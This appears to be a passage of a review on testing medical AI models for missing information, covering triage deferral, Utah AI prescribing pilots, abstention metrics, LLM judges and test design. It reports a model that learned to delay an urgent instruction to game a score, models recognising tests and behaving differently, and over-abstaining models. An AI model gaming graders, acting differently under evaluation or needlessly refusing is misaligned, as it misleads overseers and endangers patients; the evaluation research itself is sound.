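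The guidelines could allow a third answer, "unknown", for missing facts. The first "yes" would set the minimum level of urgency, and only unanswered questions above it could raise that level. The system would need to ask only those questions, and would hand the case over if the caller couldn't answer one that mattered. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version in which "unknown" leads to a question or to deferral to a nurse.

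Deferring to a nurse on the telephone makes sense if she asks better questions than the model, but the evidence on the safety of telephone nurses' decisions is mixed. Five expert nurses chose the right level of care 94.4% of the time on 50 of the publisher's cases, compared with 98% for ALLMTS. The nurses worked from written cases, which is easier than questioning a frightened caller.

*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (2011), a research review by Huibers, Smits and colleagues, reports that triage of real calls was safe for 97% of all callers and 89% of those with urgent problems. In studies that used simulated high-risk patients, it was safe only 46% of the time.

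The 97% figure is high partly because most callers are not seriously ill. A model would hand over its difficult cases, so the lower figures are more relevant, although the simulated patients may have been harder to assess than a typical case the model hands over. The figures aren't directly comparable with the error rates of chatbots, which answered different cases. They do show that talking to a person doesn't replace an examination. If the question is whether a belly is rigid, the model should send the user to a clinic or emergency department rather than a helpline.

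### Reviewing prescriptions by number

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments before any doctor has seen the patient. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review to control the risk. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. As a further control, the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

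The short list limits the harm a mistake can do, so by Chow's rule the system can reasonably answer with less certainty than it would need for a stomach ache. The wrong cream could still delay the diagnosis of another skin disease.

The stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on how difficult each case is. A hard-to-identify rash in the 501st patient would get less scrutiny than ordinary acne in the first. Early review can also miss rare problems. If a problem affects one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does.

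Random checks can't replace a rule for cases where the system can't assess the patient's skin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company leaves such details to the company's safety protocol, which it makes binding. A safe protocol would have the system withhold the prescription and refer the patient to someone who can look at the skin. A physician who reviews only what the system collected would lack the same information.

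The agreement lasts twelve months and is explicitly not an endorsement of the technology. It forbids Nolla Health from excluding liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service. That liability gives the company a financial reason to refer doubtful cases, which might otherwise only cost it money.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that. A renewal usually needs less new information because a clinician has already made the diagnosis, but the patient's blood pressure or kidney function may have changed since. Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board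 Concerns* (2026).

### When handing over costs too much

A cautious threshold for handing over cases can overwhelm the people who examine them. If a chatbot with 10,000 medical conversations a day handed over half of them, as Decision2Care did with its cases, clinics would have to see 5,000 more patients a day. Many would need no care and would delay it for the others. A clinic with 500 free appointments should give them to the patients whose treatment an examination is most likely to change. These may not be the patients with the lowest confidence scores.

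Delay also changes which handover is best. Seeing the nurse in person is worthwhile only if the drawbacks total less than the 0.47 that her examination saves. That is probably true if she can see the user within an hour. If her next appointment is on Thursday, the user may get much worse before then, and the model should send them straight to the emergency department.

Some people have no doctor to see. *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* (Bebinger, 2026) reports that about 17% of American adults have no primary care physician. One of them, Tammy MacDonald, called ten practices near her home in Massachusetts after her doctor died, and none was taking new patients. A system that told her to see her doctor would be no more useful to her than one that declined to answer.

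If a user has no doctor, the model should name a place that will accept them, such as a walk-in clinic, and say how soon they need to get there. If the risk is low enough to wait, it can ask them to take their temperature and pulse, and it can explain which results or new symptoms should send them to the emergency department. But if the chance of an emergency is 10% and the user can't reach a nurse, going to the emergency department is far better than staying at home, and having no doctor is a reason to go sooner.

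## How can one test whether a model knows what it cannot observe?

A company that lets a model decide when to hand over a case needs to know how often the model overlooks a missing fact. The published tests have weaknesses that a better design can avoid.

### Building one question

The woman with a pregnancy in her fallopian tube makes a good example, because her treatment depends on vital signs that any nurse can measure. A test author could turn her case into a question as follows:

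1. Choose a decision. A junior doctor asks whether to give methotrexate or call the surgeons. Asking for the diagnosis would not work, because it is the same for a stable patient and for one who is bleeding.
2. Remove one observation. The author deletes the vital signs, along with anything that gives them away, such as a remark that the woman fainted when she stood up. The shortened message still has to read naturally.
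3. Have experts confirm that the answer now depends on the missing observation. Several clinicians separately decide what to do if her blood pressure is 78/45 and her pulse 128, and what to do if they are 120/75 and 76. If they would operate in the first case and consider methotrexate in the second, the shortened question is undeterminable.
4. Keep matched versions that are answerable. One is the original message, with the low blood pressure. Another leaves out the vital signs but says that the woman has collapsed and is barely conscious, so the doctor should call the surgeons whatever the reading is.
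5. Let the model reply in its own words. Graders then check whether the reply names the missing fact, says how it matters and gives a safe next step.

The expert check can remove a lot of questions. In MedAbstain, it would have removed about a fifth of those that people reviewed.

Matched versions prevent a model from scoring well by always abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that *AbstentionBench* mixes answerable questions into each of its datasets for this reason. The closer the match, the less a model can rely on topic or style. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a test with language puzzles, creates each unsolvable puzzle by making a single deletion from a solvable one.

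In the example, "Please consult a specialist" would get no credit, and "I would need her blood pressure" would get credit only for naming the missing fact. Full marks would go to a reply such as "Measure her pulse and blood pressure now. If she is stable, methotrexate may be an option. If not, she may be bleeding internally, so call the surgeons." *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar scale from 1 to 5. A generic hedge gets 2, and naming the source of the uncertainty gets 3. To get 5, the reply must also separate what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, propose a proportionate next step.

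Reporting these marks separately helps because some models detect that information is missing but answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* does this for detection and abstention.

### Why recall is not enough

Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. One model always says a fact is missing instead of answering. A second, selective model does this for 90 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones, and a third never does it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three are right whenever they answer an answerable question.

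As in AbstainEQA, *abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and *abstention precision* is the share of its abstentions that are justified. The other usual measures are:
- *Excessive abstention rate*: the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.
- *Coverage*: the share of all questions that it answers.
- *Risk*: the share of its answers that are wrong. A definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong here, even if it happens to be correct.
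- *Cost-weighted score*: the sum of all mistakes, each weighted by the harm it does. In this example, a premature judgment has a weight of 5 and a needless abstention has a weight of 1.

| Measure | Always flags | Selective | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | 50% | 95% | undefined |
| Excessive abstention rate | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Coverage | 0% | 52.5% | 100% |
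| Risk | undefined | 9.5% | 50% |
| Total cost | 100 | 55 | 500 |

The model that always flags has the best recall, but its penalty is almost twice that of the selective model. It would be useless to a doctor, who would get the same reply whether or not the message contained the blood pressure.

The ranking by total penalty depends on how the two errors are weighted. The selective model makes 10 premature judgments and 5 needless abstentions, so its penalty is 10c + 5 if a premature judgment counts c times as much as a needless abstention. This is lower than the penalty of 100 for the model that always flags only if c is below 9.5. With the ratio of 50 from the stomach ache example, the selective model's penalty would be 505, far above 100.

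The model that always flags would win partly because half of the test questions are unanswerable. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 real messages are unanswerable. The selective model then makes 10 premature judgments and 45 needless abstentions. If each premature judgment counts as much as 50 needless abstentions, its weighted error total is 545, compared with 900 for always flagging. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question can therefore lead to the wrong choice of model, unless its author reweights the results to match real use. The selective model's precision also changes with the mix, falling from 95% to 67%.

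The example assigns no cost to a justified flag, on the assumption that somebody has to take the measurement anyway. In other settings, every abstention takes up an expert's time. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that detect defects in drone photographs of power lines, sets separate costs for a missed defect, a false alarm and a photograph sent for manual review. If the review were free, a model could keep lowering its apparent cost by abstaining more. The paper recommends calculating the cost ratio at which one model overtakes another, for a range of review costs and defect rates. This is more honest than reporting a single total, because few people can say whether a missed emergency is 20 or 50 times as bad as a needless visit.

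Coverage and risk are most useful when plotted as a curve. The test author ranks a model's answers by its confidence, keeps the most confident tenth, then the most confident fifth, and so on, and plots the risk at each level of coverage. A better model makes fewer errors at the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models at matched coverage, since accuracy on the answered questions alone doesn't reflect how many the model left out. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better. However, this measure gives every error the same weight, however harmful it is, and has no place for conditional answers, which neither decline the question nor commit to one answer.

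A test can also tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match that threshold, t. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) discusses thresholds of 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9 points, and shows that this is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the same scores down, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. On this scale, the selective model would average 0.08 points per question at a threshold of 75%, but only 0.0025 at 90%, barely more than the zero it would get by never answering.

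### Four models and their judges

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), the physician Koyar Afrasyab tested how models respond to incomplete messages. Afrasyab took the first 50 conversations from a subset of HealthBench, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged that important information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, instead of answering as if the information were complete.

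The table shows the share of replies that failed. In the last column, each model is judged only by the three models from other companies.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5's rate of overconfident replies more than doubled, rising by 16 percentage points, when it did not grade itself, and it fell from second place to third. Part of this rise reflects general leniency, because GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models. After an adjustment for this, about 10 points remained, which could be due to chance with 50 replies. Across all four models, however, judges favoured their own replies slightly more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.04).

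Three physicians rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had rated them. Two were independent and the third was Afrasyab. The judges found suitable uncertainty in 66% to 84% of these replies. The stricter independent physician found it in 52% and the other in 70%, which is within the judges' range, so the judges were clearly too lenient only by the stricter physician's standard. That physician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had passed.

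The two independent clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50 replies. Afrasyab suggests that they may have had different policies. One doctor may want the model to ask before giving any advice, while another may accept conditional advice if the model states the uncertainty. A test author should choose between these policies before grading starts. By the definitions used here, a good conditional answer should pass.

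The shortened messages are the study's main weakness. The 50 rated replies answered 33 different messages, of which only 19 were underdetermined and 14 were still answerable. Seven of the 33 were rewriting or administrative tasks, where clinical uncertainty is the wrong thing to look for. The deletion also cut off 24 of the messages mid-word. One ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini pointed out that the question seemed to be cut off, guessed the rest and answered confidently, and the judge failed the reply.

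A half-finished word is much easier to notice than a missing blood pressure reading. Messages cut off mid-word may also explain part of the disagreement between judges and physicians. The judges' pass rate was 27 percentage points higher than the physician majority's for replies to these messages, but only 4 points higher for the 12 replies to messages that ended naturally. Twelve replies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the study provides little evidence that judges are too lenient when a message reads normally and lacks one important fact.

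Afrasyab, the study's only author, rated replies, decided which messages were underdetermined and founded the company that paid for the work. The comparison with the stricter clinician doesn't depend on the author's ratings, but the count of 19 does. The study also has no matched, answerable versions of the messages graded in the same way, so a model that flagged every message would have come first. It recommends a better design for future tests, deleting one named clinical fact while keeping the message fluent.

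### Can a language model do the grading?

Physicians can't read every reply in a large test, so test authors need to know when they can rely on a judge instead. High agreement with physicians is not enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a judge grades 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and wrongly rejects five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none, though its agreement is still 90%.

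This can happen with real judges too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a system for children's doctors in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the same judges had to give a pass or fail instead, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of judges agreed with the physicians no better than the best single judge did.

LLM judges are especially bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Abou Mrad et al., 2026) removed facts from clinical notes and tested eight kinds of judge. The judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a missing fact, although they detected added or altered content well. They improved when they checked each fact from the conversation against the note. A judge may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Same Verdict,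 Different Reasons* (2026), judges and clinicians who agreed that an answer was incomplete rarely named the same omission.

The test described above avoids much of this problem because its author knows which fact is missing. The judge can check for specific content, such as a request for the blood pressure and an explanation of what a low reading would mean, without having to work out what a good reply should have mentioned.

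General questions about overconfidence work less well. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three judges checked 1,200 replies for several kinds of risk. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.64 for statements about urgency but only 0.31 for overconfident claims.

Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient, so test designers cannot apply the same correction to all of them. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice, two judges rated safety well above the experts' consensus, although the three experts disagreed so much with each other that their consensus means little. But in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), judges scored safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026)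 also found that one judge, GPT-5.4-nano, was too strict. In one sample, it caught all six replies that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but it also rejected 45% of the safe ones.

Each test therefore needs its own comparison with physicians, and a small change to the judge can invalidate an earlier comparison. In an audit cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. They recommend choosing the judge's model and instructions before the test and leaving them unchanged. They also want clinicians to check a random sample of the replies that passed, without seeing the judge's verdict, because the judge doesn't refer mistakes it fails to detect.

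Physicians are not a perfect standard either. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a physician reviewed GPT-5.4's replies to 20 hard-to-triage cases. The physician rated the model's description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 every time, but agreed with its choice of urgency in only 10. A model can correctly explain what is unknown and still choose an action that a reasonable doctor would not. In such cases, it is fairer to grade the explanation.

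### Stricter tests for triage

A model that triages patients without a clinician needs more than a good score on fixed questions. Sivanathan and colleagues make three demands of any test that is meant to justify this use:

- The test must withhold information by design. Its authors decide what a simulated patient leaves out and vary how much is missing. They know the correct diagnosis and the right action, but the model doesn't.
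- The score must weight errors by harm. It should count missed dangerous conditions, unnecessary referrals and how many turns the model needs to reach a safe decision. It should also measure what the model does, because its own account of its reasoning may be wrong.
- The authors must validate the simulated patients. Clinicians should be unable to tell the transcripts from real ones, rare dangerous conditions should appear at realistic rates, and results should predict how the model does with real patients.

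The first demand, an expert check, takes 25 hours in total if three clinicians each spend five minutes per question on 100 questions. A company that offers health advice to millions of people can easily afford that, and it can reuse the questions until they leak into training data.

Validating the simulated patients takes far more work. If 2% of a chatbot's users have an emergency, researchers would have to follow about 5,000 users to find 100 emergencies, and find out weeks later what was wrong with them. Even if the model missed none of the 100, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. A simulation with realistic rates would also be inefficient, since nearly all of its patients would be harmless cases. Including many extra emergencies and correcting the final score for them makes more sense.

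The comparison with real people is still necessary, because simulated users can make a chatbot look far safer than it is, as they did in the study by Bean and colleagues.

Weighting errors by harm is right in principle, but it can favour models that raise the alarm too often, as it did with the ratio of 50 in the 200-question example. Counting unnecessary referrals, as Sivanathan and colleagues call for, helps only if the test includes enough patients who can safely stay at home.

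The second study by Afrasyab shows that a safety score can be misleading on its own. The study prompted four models to list the evidence they had and lacked, judge whether they had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis if they did not. Across 1,200 pairs of replies, the share that GPT-5.4-nano judged overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found a drop of only 13.1 percentage points.

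On cases with complete information, however, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 lost 2 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7 and Grok 4.3 lost 10, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% to 17%. Someone looking only at the safety score would have missed how much the prompt reduced Gemini's accuracy. A single language model graded these diagnoses and no clinician checked them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

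The prompt also made the models ask for missing information in 63.8% of replies, up from 10.6%, but they identified the removed evidence in only 19.4%, up from 8.3%. Some of their other questions may have been sensible, because the deleted fact was not always the most important one. Still, a test that gave full credit for any question would have made the improvement look much larger than it was. This is a good reason to grade replies on whether they name the fact that experts have confirmed to be decisive.

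Adding up marks can cause a similar problem if a company uses the score to train its model. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and recovered the lost points by adding extra advice. A reply about an emergency should therefore get no credit unless it gives the urgent instruction early. The company should also keep some questions secret and use them only for the final check.

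### Ruling out other explanations

A model can pass a test of missing information without checking whether anything is missing, because the wording of a question may reveal whether it is answerable, as it did in AbstainEQA. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports the same problem with surface wording. It therefore adds a test in which real users wrote both the answerable and the unanswerable questions in the same place and over the same period.

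A test author can train a simple program on the words of some questions and see whether it recognises the unanswerable ones among the rest. If it does much better than chance, the questions need rewriting. Length is an obvious clue, since deleting a fact makes a message shorter. To correct for this, the author can remove an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the woman's eye colour, from the answerable version.

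Tests also need to control for the answer format, because forced choices changed the triage advice of several models. A test author can give each model the same message twice, once with fixed options and once without. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results depend on the wording, the answer format and the conversion of free text into categories. Even careful rewriting can change a case. A physician compared 60 rewritten messages with the originals and found that eight had altered the urgency or the content, so the team replaced them.

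Graders should also separate what a reply recommends from whether they agree with it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to look again at 15 disputed replies. The physician agreed with at least one of the two judges about what each reply recommended. But in nine of the 15 cases, the physician's own choice of urgency was outside the range the original test accepted, so most of the apparent grading errors were disagreements about medicine.

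The options in a test can reveal that something is missing. To prevent this, Yang and Wu did not tell the models how much of the evidence they had, and showed the list of available questions only after a model had decided to ask one. The test also exposed needless questions, as Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all of it. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made more correct diagnoses and about as many wrong ones, so adding the options to ask and to defer had mainly made it more reluctant to answer.

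Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models achieved AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" rating than a random real conversation. The models date from before the summer of 2026, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

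The models in that study were asked directly, so they might not consider the question in an ordinary conversation. Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a model behaved more as it does in real use after researchers altered its internal activations to reduce its awareness of being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

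Recognising a test could make a model flag missing information more often or less often. A model that treats a case as a safety test may flag more gaps than it would for a real patient. One that treats it as an exam may guess, because exam questions normally have answers. Case descriptions with exact times and neatly ordered symptoms probably look like exams, so real messages, used with the users' consent, would make better test material. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is along with its results. The test's author could also compare how often a model flags the missing blood pressure in messages it classifies as tests and in those it classifies as real.
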